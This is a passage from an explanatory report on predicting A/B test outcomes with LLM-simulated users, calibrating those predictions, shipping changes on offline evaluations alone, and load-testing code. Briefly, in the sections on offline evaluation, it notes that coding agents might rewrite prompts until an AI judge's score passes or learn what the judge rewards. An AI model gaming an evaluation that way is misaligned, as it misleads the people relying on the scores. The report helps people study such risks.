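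SimAB was more accurate when the vote was decided quickly. The paper's abstract reports 83 per cent accuracy for high-confidence cases. The main text reports 75 per cent for tests that needed at most 70 agents, which were 60 per cent of the total, and over 80 per cent for the smaller group that needed at most 20. The published rates for the 70-agent group are consistent with 21 correct verdicts out of 28, compared with 17 for always choosing the new version. Rieder and colleagues seem to have set these limits after seeing how accuracy varied across the same tests, so a new set of tests might show a smaller improvement.

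A significant vote shows only that the LLM has a consistent preference, which may be unrelated to what users prefer. When Rieder and colleagues showed 1,000 agents two identical images in a fixed order, 749 voted for the second image and 126 for the first. Alternating the order nearly eliminated this bias. Anyone who builds a simulator can run the same check by giving it two copies of one page.

The wording of the task can matter just as much. Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, built 935 personas from anonymised shopping records and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play them. They compared four ways of asking about 20 past tests that measured clicks and 20 that measured subscriptions. The table shows how often the simulation predicted the direction of the effect correctly.

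| Format | Clicks | Subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| One version at a time, yes or no | 40% | 40% |
| One version at a time, score from 1 to 10 | 40% | 45% |
| Both versions together, yes or no | 45% | 80% |
| Both versions together, score from 1 to 10 | 75% | 80% |

The two formats closest to a real user's experience did no better than chance. The best format also depended on the model. Scoring both versions was 78 per cent accurate across all 40 tests with Sonnet but 60 per cent accurate with Claude Opus, a larger model. Opus did better with yes-or-no answers.

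With only 20 tests for each metric, one result moves the accuracy by five points. If several formats are tried on the same tests, the best one's accuracy therefore overstates how well it will do on new tests, just as the best of several product versions tends to owe part of its lead to luck. Benomar and colleagues also began with more than 90 candidate tests and left out those with ambiguous results. A company can't do this with a new idea, because it doesn't yet know whether the real result will be clear.

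Realistic personas seem to help. Without any persona, the model got 45 per cent of the click tests and 65 per cent of the subscription tests right. Personas that contained only details such as age and income lowered the subscription score to 30 per cent. Personas from a public set of shopping records raised the scores to 70 per cent on clicks and 90 per cent on subscriptions, so a company may not need private data about its own customers.

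Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) came closer to real use in *AGENT A/B* by letting agents shop on Amazon.com. Each agent had a persona and a shopping task, such as finding a smart speaker for under $40. Half of the 1,000 agents saw the usual list of search filters, and half saw a shorter list without the less relevant ones. With the shorter list, 414 agents bought something, compared with 403 with the full list. A parallel test on two million customers found a difference in the same direction.

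One match is weak evidence, since a coin toss would have matched half the time. The paper reports the simulated difference as statistically significant, but the usual calculation from those purchase counts does not support this. If the lists were equally good, a gap of 11 or more buyers would occur by chance in over a third of such simulations. Lu and colleagues don't give the size of the effect on real customers.

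The agents also shopped differently from people. They took about six actions per session, while customers took 16, and they searched 1.4 times, compared with 6.4 for customers. They clicked on filters, the feature the test had changed, nearly twice as often as customers did.

### Why survey experiments are easier to predict

LLMs have a much better record of predicting the results of survey experiments, in which people read different messages and then answer questions. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments from the United States, with almost 120,000 participants and 469 measured effects. According to Bickley, of the QUT School of Economics and Finance, the researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents and asked how each would answer. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones.

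*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and actual sizes of 476 effects. In the final study, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of many people. Its predictions also correlated strongly with the results of experiments still unpublished when its training data ended, so it wasn't simply remembering them.

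A high correlation means the LLM puts effects in roughly the right order and proportion, but it doesn't mean their size is right. If every predicted effect were exactly double the real one, the correlation would be a perfect 1. GPT-4 did predict effects about twice as large as the real ones.

Survey answers are probably easier for LLMs to predict than clicks because both the respondent and the LLM are given a message and asked to respond to it. LLMs also learn from text in which people state opinions. A website visitor may never look at a banner. Even if they do, whether they click may depend on how fast the page loads or whether they planned to buy anything that day, which neither a persona nor a screenshot shows.

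LLMs also rank options more accurately when their effects differ more. An LLM whose forecasts are typically off by two points, for example, will usually rank a message that shifts opinion by eight points above one that shifts it by one point, but it can do little better than guess between two banners whose click rates differ by a tenth of a point. Using public ratings of books, jokes and films, Benomar and colleagues had simulated users predict which of two items people had rated higher, and found that accuracy rose steadily with the gap between the ratings. Since most changes to websites have small effects, the results of many product tests are hard to forecast.

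GPT-4's accuracy varied even within social science. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the 606 real effects in a second collection of 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once. Experts' combined forecasts were about as accurate as GPT-4's, so these effects may be hard for both to predict for some of the same reasons.

### How large the effect will be

The manager of the sign-up form needs to know the size of an effect as well as its direction, to weigh the gain against the information that the company would lose. In the 67 marketing comparisons, the simulation's average error was several times the median real effect. Hut and Masoero suggest that an LLM asked to choose between two versions responds more decisively to a difference between them than customers do.

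To calibrate the simulation, they first simulated customers in the period before each test, when everybody saw the old version, and compared the simulated clicks with the real ones. This gave them a correction for the LLM's tendency to overestimate activity, which they then applied to the simulated test. On 16 tests, the correction reduced the squared error about 77-fold after they had subtracted the noise in the real results, so the typical error became roughly nine times smaller.

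That improvement doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Suppose the real effects of two changes are +1 and −1 points, and the simulation predicts +9 for both. The squared errors are 64 and 100, or 164 in total. If calibration shrinks both predictions to +0.5, the total falls to 2.5, a 66-fold improvement. But both predictions are still positive, so a team relying on them would still launch the harmful change. Hut and Masoero do not report launch alignment after calibration, so it's unclear whether the corrected simulations would have led to better launch decisions.

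*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, by three researchers at Spotify, works out when calibration recovers the true effect. It treats the LLM's outcome as a surrogate for the human one. The company first collects cases in which it has both, and uses them to estimate a calibration function:

μ(*x*, *y*\*) = average human outcome for people with characteristics *x* and LLM outcome *y*\*

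It then simulates the new test, replaces each LLM outcome with the corresponding value of μ, and takes the difference between the two arms.

Suppose 38 per cent of similar people completed the form when the LLM predicted 40 per cent, and 40 per cent did when it predicted 50 per cent. A ten-point difference in predictions then corresponds to a two-point difference in actual completion rates. If the LLM predicts 40 per cent for the long form and 48 per cent for the short one, calibration reduces the expected gain from eight points to 1.6. Calibration can work even when the LLM's predictions are wrong, as long as they have a stable relationship with what people do.

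Two assumptions have to hold. The first, surrogacy, is that once the company knows a visitor's characteristics and the LLM's prediction, knowing which form the visitor saw adds nothing to its estimate of whether they will complete it. This fails if the form affects people in a way that the LLM's prediction doesn't reflect. For example, if one of the deleted fields rejected foreign phone numbers, a screenshot wouldn't show the fault, so the prediction would leave out the benefit of removing that field and the calibrated forecast would be too low.

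The second assumption, comparability, is that the relationship between the LLM's predictions and human outcomes is the same in the new test as in the calibration data. The assumption could fail if the company calibrated on desktop visitors and then simulated visitors on phones. The company also has to keep the same model, prompt and settings, which may be difficult because, as Bickley notes, providers can change or retire a model without notice.

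Random variation in the LLM's answers causes a further error. If the calibration function is a straight line fitted to noisy predictions, the estimated effect tends towards *R* times the true effect, where

*R* = *S* / (*S* + *N*/*K*)

Here *S* is the variance of the LLM's average predictions among people with the same characteristics, *N* is the variance between repeated answers to the same prompt, and *K* is the number of answers the company averages per person. If *N* is four times *S*, one answer per person recovers 20 per cent of the effect, and averaging ten recovers 71 per cent.

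The Spotify researchers tried calibration on headlines that the website Upworthy had tested on its readers between 2013 and 2015. They chose 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. They had GPT-4o mini predict each headline's click rate ten times and averaged the predictions. Real readers clicked less often on questions, which GPT-4o mini predicted correctly, but it underestimated the difference.

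| Estimate | Effect of a question headline, in percentage points | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real readers | −0.116 | 100% |
| LLM without calibration | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The last two calibrations used machine-learning methods that can fit curved relationships. According to the paper, they close the gap, meaning the remaining difference is within sampling error. But their best estimates still miss about a third of the effect. These figures are also averages over hundreds of tests, while an editor choosing between two headlines needs to know the effect in a single test.

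LLM predictions were too small in these tests but too large in the Amazon and survey studies. A company that halved every simulated effect because of the survey results would have reduced the Upworthy estimate to about a fifth of the true effect. The studies used different models, prompts and outcomes, any of which could explain the difference. No fixed discount can correct both errors, so a company has to calibrate on its own past tests, with the model and prompt it intends to use.

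### Changes unlike any tested before

Past tests are a good basis for calibrating an LLM's predictions when the new change resembles them. A company that has tested 200 headlines can check an LLM against all 200, but it can also learn a good deal about the next headline from those results without a simulation. If it wants to replace its sign-up form with a spoken conversation, it has no comparable results. A simulation would save far more work in this case, because the company could try the idea before building it. But the company couldn't check whether a calibration based on tests of forms also holds for conversations.

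*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* centrally warns that the assumptions are hardest to justify for novel changes, where simulation could be most useful. A company can use old tests to check for failures of surrogacy by seeing whether the calibrated predictions are right on average for each version. If people who saw the new versions consistently did better than predicted, the assumption was false. Passing this check on old tests doesn't guarantee that surrogacy will hold for the next change, which may affect people in ways the LLM's predictions don't capture.

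The researchers also derive a limit on the error that arises when the calibration data cover different kinds of cases from the new test. They tested it by calibrating on the earlier Upworthy tests and predicting the later ones. The two distributions overlapped by only about 18 per cent, and the limit was larger than any possible error in click rates, so it was uninformative. The actual error from this source was tiny, but the researchers could measure this only because they had the readers' clicks.

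Better training may extend the range of changes that an LLM can predict. The Spotify researchers expect surrogacy to be most plausible for a model trained on a product's past experiments, including which version each user saw. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on data from 2.9 million responses to 210 experiments, which improved predictions even for studies outside the training data.

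However, a study that is new to a model can still be of a familiar kind. Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* lists poor generalisation to new settings among the weaknesses of simulated participants, and Rieder and colleagues expect their agents to become less reliable as a design departs from existing websites. For a novel change, the company can check the simulation against a small pilot with real users. The pilot is more useful when a bad launch would do serious harm, and in high-stakes cases it may have to be almost as large as an ordinary A/B test.

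### Where simulations can still help

An inaccurate simulation can still be useful to a company with more ideas than it can test. Suppose the company has 100 ideas, ten of which are real improvements, and enough traffic for 20 live tests. SimAB chose the new version in 79 per cent of the tests that version had won and 53 per cent of those it had lost. At those rates, about eight good ideas and 48 bad ones would pass the screening. If the company tested 20 of these ideas at random, it could expect about three to be good, compared with two if it had skipped the simulation.

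That is a real but small benefit, and the company would lose two of its ten good ideas. The rates come from only 45 tests, all with clear results, so the gain could be smaller for ideas that make little difference. The company must still decide separately which changes need a live test.

The agents' explanations may be more useful than their votes. The 14 practitioners who tried SimAB often valued its explanations more than its verdict. If several agents complain that they can't see the price without scrolling, a designer can open the page and check, whether or not the agents picked the right version.

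Simulations might also warn of harm to small groups, which live tests often have too few users to detect. For example, a company could create hundreds of personas who use screen readers. In Lu and colleagues' simulation, older agents spent more with the short filter list and younger ones spent less. That difference would be a reason to look at younger customers separately in the live test.

But simulations may be least accurate for the people companies know least about. When Benomar and colleagues replaced their personas of heavy shoppers with a more representative set, accuracy on click tests fell from 75 to 60 per cent. They suspect that the LLM relied on generic reasoning when it had few records of a person's behaviour. In the survey study, some differences in accuracy favoured white and Republican respondents. Hut and Masoero warn that screening could discard changes that would have helped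 poorly represented customers. A simulation that predicts harm to a group is therefore a good reason to check with real members of that group, but one that predicts no harm is not evidence that the group is safe.

The safest use of AI predictions is the one that Arbour and colleagues studied, which adjusts the result of an experiment with real people. The predictions use only what the company knew about each visitor before assigning them to a version, and the adjustment is:

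adjusted effect = difference in real outcomes − *b* × difference in predicted outcomes

The coefficient *b* measures how strongly the predictions track real outcomes. Suppose 43 per cent of visitors complete the short form and 40 per cent complete the long one. Before the visitors saw either form, the LLM had predicted rates of 41 and 39 per cent for the two groups. By chance, the short form seems to have received more visitors who were likely to sign up anyway. If *b* is 0.5, the adjusted gain is 3 − 0.5 × 2, or two percentage points.

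This works even if the LLM cannot predict how people will react to a shorter form, because the estimate of the change's effect still comes from comparing randomly assigned groups.

*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) compares several ways of combining language-model predictions with human outcomes and examines when each makes an experiment more precise. Van Loon and Kanopka also provide software that helps researchers choose a method and divide their budget between recruiting people and generating predictions. For a company with little traffic, a slightly more precise test of 2,000 real visitors is probably more useful than a simulation of 200,000 visitors.

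## Deciding which changes need a live test

A company with a long list of AI recommendations can't test every one live. Some tests would cost more than they could save, and cheaper evidence may be enough for some changes.

### What a test is worth

Suppose an LLM recommends a new layout for a shop's checkout page. Judging from past redesigns, the manager sees a 30 per cent chance of gaining $100,000 over the next year and a 70 per cent chance of losing $50,000. On average, launching the layout untested would bring in

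0.3 × $100,000 − 0.7 × $50,000 = −$5,000

so the manager should decline it. A perfect test would reveal which of the two outcomes lies ahead. The company would then launch only in the good case and gain 0.3 × $100,000, or $30,000, on average. That is the most the manager should pay for any test of this change.

A test is worth more when the decision is close. If the chance of the gain were one in three, launching and declining would be equally good, and a perfect test would be worth about $33,300. If the chance were 90 per cent, the manager would launch even without a test. A test would be worth at most $5,000 because it could only prevent the occasional loss.

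A test is worth less when the change can be reversed. If the company could catch a bad layout and restore the old one after losing $10,000, launching untested would bring in $23,000 on average, and a perfect test would add only $7,000. But someone has to notice the harm, and a seasonal rise in sales can hide it. Releasing a change to only a few customers at first also limits the loss. Neither a limited release nor a plan to reverse the change helps much if the change deletes data.

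Time spent testing also costs money. Suppose the test takes a tenth of the year and shows each version to half the customers. If the layout is good, half the customers get it late, which costs $5,000. If it is bad, half use it during the test, which costs $2,500. These possible losses reduce the expected value of the test from $30,000 to $26,750.

Real tests also make mistakes. If a test approves a share *h* of good changes and a share *f* of bad ones, its value here is

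$30,000 × *h* − $35,000 × *f*

A test that approves 80 per cent of good changes and 10 per cent of bad ones is worth $20,500. SimAB, the simulator that votes on screenshots, approves 79 per cent of good changes and 53 per cent of bad ones, which lowers the value to about $5,000. That is still more than a simulation costs.

*A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017) treats A/B tests in this way, as a choice between shipping a change and not shipping it. The usual threshold for statistical significance can be too strict for that choice. According to *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024), which uses estimates from Netflix, the best rule is to ship whenever the expected effect is positive, given the test result and the record of past ideas. If ideas do slight harm on average, the observed gain must exceed

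average harm × (standard error of the test / standard deviation of true effects)²

Suppose ideas lower sales by 0.1 per cent on average, their true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the test has a standard error of one percentage point. An observed gain of 0.4 per cent is enough to justify making the change, although the usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96 per cent. With four times as many users, a gain of 0.1 per cent is enough. This calculation leaves out other drawbacks of a change, such as having to maintain more complicated code.

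A person who can't judge a recommendation may have no basis for a figure like the 30 per cent. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) proposes a statistic for this situation, the A-value, which doesn't depend on one chosen set of probabilities. It is the cost at which collecting more data and deciding immediately are equally good when compared by worst-case regret, the furthest the result could fall short of the best possible decision. Another test is worth running if it costs less than the A-value.

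### What an offline evaluation has to predict

An offline evaluation is often much cheaper than a live test, so a team may want to ship changes based on its results alone. Teams usually check first that the AI judge agrees with people. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) distinguishes four claims that such checks might support and argues that a decision to ship needs the fourth.

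| Level | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Output | The judge's verdicts on individual replies match people's verdicts |
| Cross-system | The evaluation ranks different models as people do |
| Unit | Within one test, the change affects each user's outcome only through the measured score |
| Trial | Across many changes, a larger gain in the evaluation predicts a larger gain for users |

Schultzberg proves that the unit level can hold in every test while the trial level fails. Suppose an AI judge gives thorough replies higher scores, and a bank has tried four changes to an LLM that answers customers' questions.

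| Change | Gain in score | Effect on problems solved, per point of score | Total effect on problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Changes A and C might concern questions about fees, where more detail helps. Changes B and D might concern stolen cards, where a long reply makes customers give up. Within each test, the score accounts for the whole effect on customers. But if a fifth change raises the score by two points, the bank can't tell from that whether the change will help customers, because changes that raised the score have harmed customers as often as they have helped them.

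The opposite can also happen. If the score measures each individual reply poorly but its average moves exactly as users' outcomes do, the evaluation fails at the unit level and still predicts perfectly which changes will help. (The surrogacy condition for simulated users is different again, since it concerns individual people's outcomes.)

### A rule for shipping without a test

Schultzberg proposes a rule with three outcomes. The company first sets a limit on the risk it will accept, such as 5 per cent. After seeing the evaluation result, it acts as follows:

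- Ship the change if the chance that its effect on users is zero or negative is at most 5 per cent.
- Kill the change if the chance that its effect on users is positive is at most 5 per cent.
- Otherwise, run an A/B test.

To estimate these chances, the company needs a log of past changes with both an evaluation result and an A/B test result. Schultzberg's example is an LLM support agent. The evaluation measures how often its replies resolve a ticket correctly. The user outcome is how often customers' problems are solved without a transfer to a human or another contact within seven days. All figures are in percentage points.

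| | Evaluation | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a change | +0.5 | +0.05 |
| Standard deviation of true effects | 2 | 0.3 |
| Standard error of a typical measurement | 1 | 0.3 |

The example assumes that true evaluation effects account for 60 per cent of the variance in true user effects, and that both follow a normal distribution. The covariance between them is then √0.6 × 2 × 0.3, or 0.465. Dividing by the variance of the observed evaluation results, 2² + 1² = 5, gives a slope of 0.093. For an observed evaluation gain of *x* points,

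expected user effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (*x* − 0.5)

The remaining variance is 0.3² − 0.465²/5, so the true user effect varies around this expectation with a standard deviation of 0.216. A normally distributed quantity has a 5 per cent chance of being more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. The company can therefore ship a change once its expected effect reaches 1.645 × 0.216, or 0.356 points, which happens when *x* is 3.79. By the same reasoning, it kills changes that score below −3.87.

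Few changes score that high or that low, so the company would ship 7.1 per cent of them, kill 2.5 per cent and test the other 90 per cent. A change that gains two points in the evaluation still has a 19 per cent chance of not helping users, compared with 43 per cent for a change that nobody has evaluated. The next table shows how much the outcome depends on the strength of the relationship.

| Variance in user effects explained | Ship above | Shipped | Killed | Tested |
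|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.28 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| 60% | 3.79 | 7.1% | 2.5% | 90.4% |
| 90% | 2.35 | 20.3% | 11.1% | 68.6% |

A company can run fewer tests by accepting more risk. With a 10 per cent limit and the middle relationship, it would ship changes above 2.94 points, kill those below −3.02 and test the rest, about 80 per cent.

The rule ignores the cost of a mistake, which should determine how much risk to accept without a test. On the checkout page, shipping a bad change could lose $50,000, so at a 5 per cent risk, a perfect test is worth 0.05 × $50,000, or $2,500. If a test costs $10,000, the manager could accept a 20 per cent risk when shipping. Killing a good change could forgo $100,000, so the limit for killing should be 10 per cent. The rule also treats tiny and disastrous losses as the same mistake, so a company that fears rare disasters needs a separate check for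 them.

### Noise in the log

Past results understate how well an evaluation predicts user effects, because both measurements contain noise. In the support-agent example, the true evaluation effects have a variance of 4 and the noise adds 1, so 4/5 of the observed variance is real. For user effects, the true variance and the noise are both 0.09, so only half is real. A team that simply squared the correlation in its log would find

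0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

and might discard a useful evaluation. The correction is to subtract the known noise from each variance before calculating the relationship, which restores the 0.6 on average if the log is large.

This works only if the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. If the team scores the same conversations that it uses to measure user outcomes, an unlucky sample can affect both. In Schultzberg's simulations with a 10 per cent limit, an error correlation of 0.5 raised the estimated relationship from about 0.6 to 0.98, and 11.6 per cent of the shipped changes failed to help users. The estimate can also be too high if the log includes only changes that had already passed an informal check, because subtracting the usual noise from such a narrow range of results can make a moderate relationship look perfect.

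Even a clean log may contain too few past changes to produce a reliable rule. In simulations with 200 past changes and a 5 per cent limit on shipped changes that fail to help, the average failure rate was 3 per cent, but 13 per cent of the simulated logs produced a rule that exceeded the limit. With 100 past changes, 20 per cent of the logs did.

### A judge that favours one version

Errors by the AI judge distort the comparison only slightly if its error rates are the same for both versions. Suppose 63 per cent of the old agent's replies are good and 65 per cent of the new one's are. The judge passes 90 per cent of good replies and 5 per cent of bad ones. It then passes 58.55 per cent of the old replies and 60.25 per cent of the new ones, so the two-point improvement appears as 1.7 points.

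Now suppose the judge handles the new agent's writing style slightly worse and recognises only 87 per cent of its good replies. The new agent's pass rate falls to 58.3 per cent, and a real gain of two points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. As with simulated users, a larger sample would not correct this.

An LLM judge's accuracy can change when a company replaces one model with another, because LLM judges tend to favour their own writing. The team can detect this by having people label a sample of replies from both versions and comparing the judge's accuracy on each. Checking the judge only on the old version's replies would miss the change.

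### Testing some approved changes at random

Once the company starts using the rule, it no longer runs A/B tests on the changes with the highest scores, so it can't see whether those changes still help users. They might stop helping if, for example, developers or coding agents learn what the judge scores highly.

Schultzberg simulated this problem with a 10 per cent limit. In each period, a company considered 150 changes and shipped about 19 of them without a test. From the seventh period on, true evaluation gains beyond two points reduced the benefit to users. The share of shipped changes that failed to help rose from about 6 to 31 per cent. A statistical alarm on the remaining A/B tests went off in only 1.7 per cent of simulations, because the company still tested few of the affected changes.

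The remedy is to A/B test a random sample of the approved changes anyway. When the company did this for 40 per cent of them, the alarm detected the problem in 96 per cent of simulations, typically three and a half periods after it began. Auditing that many changes adds about eight tests per period, which is a lot for a small company. But the audits needn't delay a launch, since most users can receive the change while a small group keeps the old version. The selection has to be random, because a team that audits only the changes it doubts won't learn how the others perform.

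### What real evaluations have predicted

Schultzberg also applied the rule to Upworthy's archive of headline tests, using one headline change from each of 183 tests. GPT-4o mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the user outcome was the click rate. Both measurements were fairly precise, but even after correction for noise, the ratings explained only 2.3 per cent of the variance in the effects on clicks. With a 10 per cent limit, a headline would have needed a rating gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to ship without a test, so all 183 changes needed a live test.

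This example is a weak test of offline evaluation in general because clarity was a poor score for predicting clicks. A headline that reveals an article's point gives readers less reason to click. The example does show that the rule can fail safely when an evaluation is precise but measures the wrong thing.

Evaluations built for a particular product have a mixed record of predicting live test results. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) compared offline scores with A/B test results for 20 versions of a model that suggests code edits as people type. None of the reported relationships was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and one reversed between phases of the project. Users tended to accept and keep more code from versions that more often made no suggestion in the first phase, but less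 in the second. With at most ten tests per phase, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship, and in both phases, versions that did better on one benchmark did tend to have their suggestions dismissed less often.

The Copilot team also tested the final model with and without changes to the editor that displays its suggestions. Compared with the previous system, the amount of accepted code still in place after 30 seconds fell by 13 per cent without the editor changes and by 3 per cent with them. The smaller fall could have been due to chance. An offline score for the model alone would be the same in both cases.

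Offline evaluation appears to have predicted customer ratings much better at the bank Nubank. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) report that versions of a support agent with fewer failures in the evaluation also received higher customer ratings. The two best versions cut the failure rate by 20 to 25 points and raised the rating by 37 points, while a version that hardly improved in the evaluation had little effect on the rating. They conclude that offline evaluation reliably predicts results with customers.

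That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The comparison covers about ten versions, all measured against a first version that could look up articles and transfer customers but couldn't replace a lost card. An evaluation can be sensitive enough to detect improvements that large but not to show whether a rewritten prompt helps. The team had also used the evaluation to exclude unpromising versions, so the log lacks the versions whose low scores might have been wrong.

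At Kuaishou, Jiang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 (about 0.45 when squared) between an AI judge's overall scores for proposed changes and the results of live tests. If the relationship were this strong in the support-agent example, a company with a 5 per cent limit would still test about 97 per cent of its changes. The true relationship may be stronger, since noise in the live tests would have lowered the measured correlation. Even so, a judge that can rank proposals may not be accurate enough to replace live tests.

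### Does the next change resemble past ones?

The rule assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the changes in the log. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in his analysis, and it may not hold for AI recommendations for several reasons.

Combining different kinds of change can create a relationship between evaluation scores and user results that exists within none of them. Suppose prompt edits do badly both in the evaluation and with users, while new models do well in both. The scores and user results will be strongly related in the combined log, but the evaluation may be useless for choosing between two prompt edits. In one constructed example, evaluation scores explained none of the variance in user results within either group, but 81 per cent of it in the combined log. A company should therefore define its categories of change before it looks at the results,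 although dividing the log leaves fewer past tests in each category.

A company may also overlook a category of changes for which the link between score and outcome is much weaker. In another simulation, a fifth of the changes were of this kind, and the company didn't know it. The company estimated the overall relationship correctly, but 26 per cent of the changes it shipped failed to help users, against a limit of 10 per cent.

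Changes produced by AI systems may not resemble the past changes in the log. If the log contains ideas from people who never saw the evaluation, it is weak evidence about changes from a coding agent that rewrites a prompt until the score passes the threshold, because the agent's changes are selected to score well with the judge. Switching to a newer LLM could also introduce kinds of changes that nobody in the company has tried.

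Users also write different prompts when a model changes. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) examines how this can lead an offline evaluation and an A/B test to rank two models differently, even if both tests are accurate. For example, if a support agent becomes able to issue refunds, more customers will ask for them, and an evaluation based on last year's conversations will contain too few such requests. The paper concludes that a company needs a live test unless it can make a good case that these shifts won't alter the ranking.

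### Choosing what to test first

An evaluation too weak to replace live tests can still help a company choose what to test first, as a simulation can. In the support-agent example, about 57 per cent of all changes help users, compared with about 90 per cent of those that gain more than 1.92 points in the evaluation. These higher-scoring changes make up 26 per cent of the total, so a company with enough traffic to test a quarter of its ideas would do much better by starting with them than by choosing at random.

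Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends running evaluations before experiments, not in place of them. Only about 12 per cent of the company's A/B tests lead to a successful change that it ships, so better screening could save a lot of traffic. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach at Nubank, which tried 29 configurations of a support agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, then ran an A/B test on the one it selected. The share of customers who finished without asking for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in customer ratings.

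If low-scoring changes never reach users, the company can't find out how many of them would have worked, and its log will gradually come to contain only changes that the judge scored highly. Testing a small random sample of the rejected changes that pose no serious risk would show whether the evaluation is screening out good ideas.

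## Load tests of code and configuration changes

A change can do well in an offline evaluation and satisfy the first few hundred users, but still fail when thousands arrive at once. Their requests compete for the same processor, lock or database connection, so code that was fast for one user may become slow for everyone. A load test deliberately creates this competition before real users encounter it.

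### Building a load test

Suppose an LLM has recommended the batched query for the order page, and the developer wants to know whether the new code can handle the busiest hour of the year. The developer first has to choose which requests to send in the test. If most customers order two or three items, testing only with 50-item orders will exaggerate the benefit. If every request is for the same order, a cache may serve almost all of them.

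Replaying recorded customer traffic avoids both mistakes, but a recording contains only what customers have already done. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes this limitation for systems that serve AI agents and addresses it with a generator that builds artificial sessions from a few settings, such as how many tools an agent calls at once. A fixed seed makes the random choices repeatable, so a tester can send the same workload to the old and new versions.

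Measurements from the first minutes are misleading because caches are still empty and some systems are still compiling the code they use most. Testers discard the results from this warm-up period and wait for a steady state, in which throughput and response times fluctuate around a stable level. People often allow too little time for warm-up. Traini and colleagues ran 586 benchmarks from 30 Java systems and found that many did not reach a steady state within the warm-up time their developers had set.

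The tester then raises the request rate in steps. At each step, they record the throughput (requests completed per second), the share of requests that fail, the tail latency, and the use of processors, memory and database connections. Failures matter even in a test of speed, because a server can often send an error page faster than a real one, which may make a broken version seem fast.

A load test should raise the number of simultaneous users in small steps near the point where performance collapses. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) measured how long a server took to begin its reply as that number rose. The delay changed sharply somewhere between 200 and 500 users. A company that expects 300 simultaneous users would have to test more levels in that range before relying on the server.

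A load test applies the demand that the company expects, including peaks. A stress test raises demand until the system fails, which shows how much spare capacity it has and whether it recovers. An endurance test applies ordinary demand for hours or days to find problems that build up slowly. *Scalable Back-End for an AI-Based Diabetes Prediction Application* (2025) also lists volume tests, which use large amounts of data, and spike tests, in which demand jumps.

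Which of these tests a developer needs depends on the recommendation. If the LLM claims that a new setting will let the server handle twice the traffic, the developer needs a stress test to check the claim. If it recommends keeping more data in memory, the developer should also run an endurance test. None of these tests covers every condition. For example, Microsoft's load tests missed the fault that caused one Microsoft 365 outage.

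### How a millisecond becomes a second

Little's law relates three of the quantities in a load test. In a steady state,

average number of requests in progress = throughput × average response time

By Little's law, if a server completes 90 requests a second and each takes 100 ms, nine requests are in progress on average. The law does not depend on how the server works, so a tester can use it to check whether results make sense.

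*MCP Bridge* (2025) reports a load test of a program that passes requests from AI systems to the tools they use. The last column of the table comes from applying Little's law to the paper's figures.

| Simultaneous clients | Requests per second | Mean response time | Requests in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 2.3 ms | 1.0 |
| 5 | 827 | 5.1 ms | 4.2 |
| 10 | 839 | 10.5 ms | 8.8 |
| 20 | 920 | 18.2 ms | 16.7 |
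| 50 | 909 | 43.1 ms | 39.2 |

Throughput hardly rose beyond five clients, so the extra clients mostly waited for each other. With 50 clients, only 39 requests were in progress on average, probably because the test was so short. It sent 100 requests at 909 a second, which takes about a ninth of a second, so starting and finishing took up much of the run. The results show roughly where throughput levels off, but 100 requests are too few to measure tail latency.

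To predict a response time, the developer also needs a model of the queue. In the simplest one, a single server handles requests one at a time. Each request needs *S* seconds of work on average, and λ requests arrive per second. By Little's law, a new request finds λ*R* others in the system on average, where *R* is the mean response time. It waits about *S* for each of them and then needs *S* itself:

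*R* = *S* + λ*R* × *S*, so *R* = *S* / (1 − λ*S*)

The product λ*S* is the load, the share of time the server is busy. Suppose the order page needs 10 ms of work per request. The table compares it with versions that need 8 ms and 11 ms.

| Work per request | Mean response at 10 requests a second | Mean response at 90 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 ms | 8.7 ms | 29 ms |
| 10 ms | 11.1 ms | 100 ms |
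| 11 ms | 12.4 ms | 1,100 ms |

At 10 requests a second, the added millisecond increases response time by about 1.2 ms. At 90 requests a second, it increases response time by a second, because it raises the load from 90 to 99 per cent and leaves the server a tenth of its former spare capacity. If each request took 12 ms of work at that rate, requests would arrive faster than the server could handle them, and the queue would grow by about seven requests every second.

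A careful reader of an LLM's new code might correctly judge that its permission check adds a millisecond to each request, and a developer who timed the page on a laptop would get the same answer. Both might approve the change, because they cannot tell from the code or a single request how busy the server is. They might also dismiss a fix that saves 2 ms, although it would cut the response time at peak hours by 71 per cent. A small benchmark in a pull request has the same limitation.

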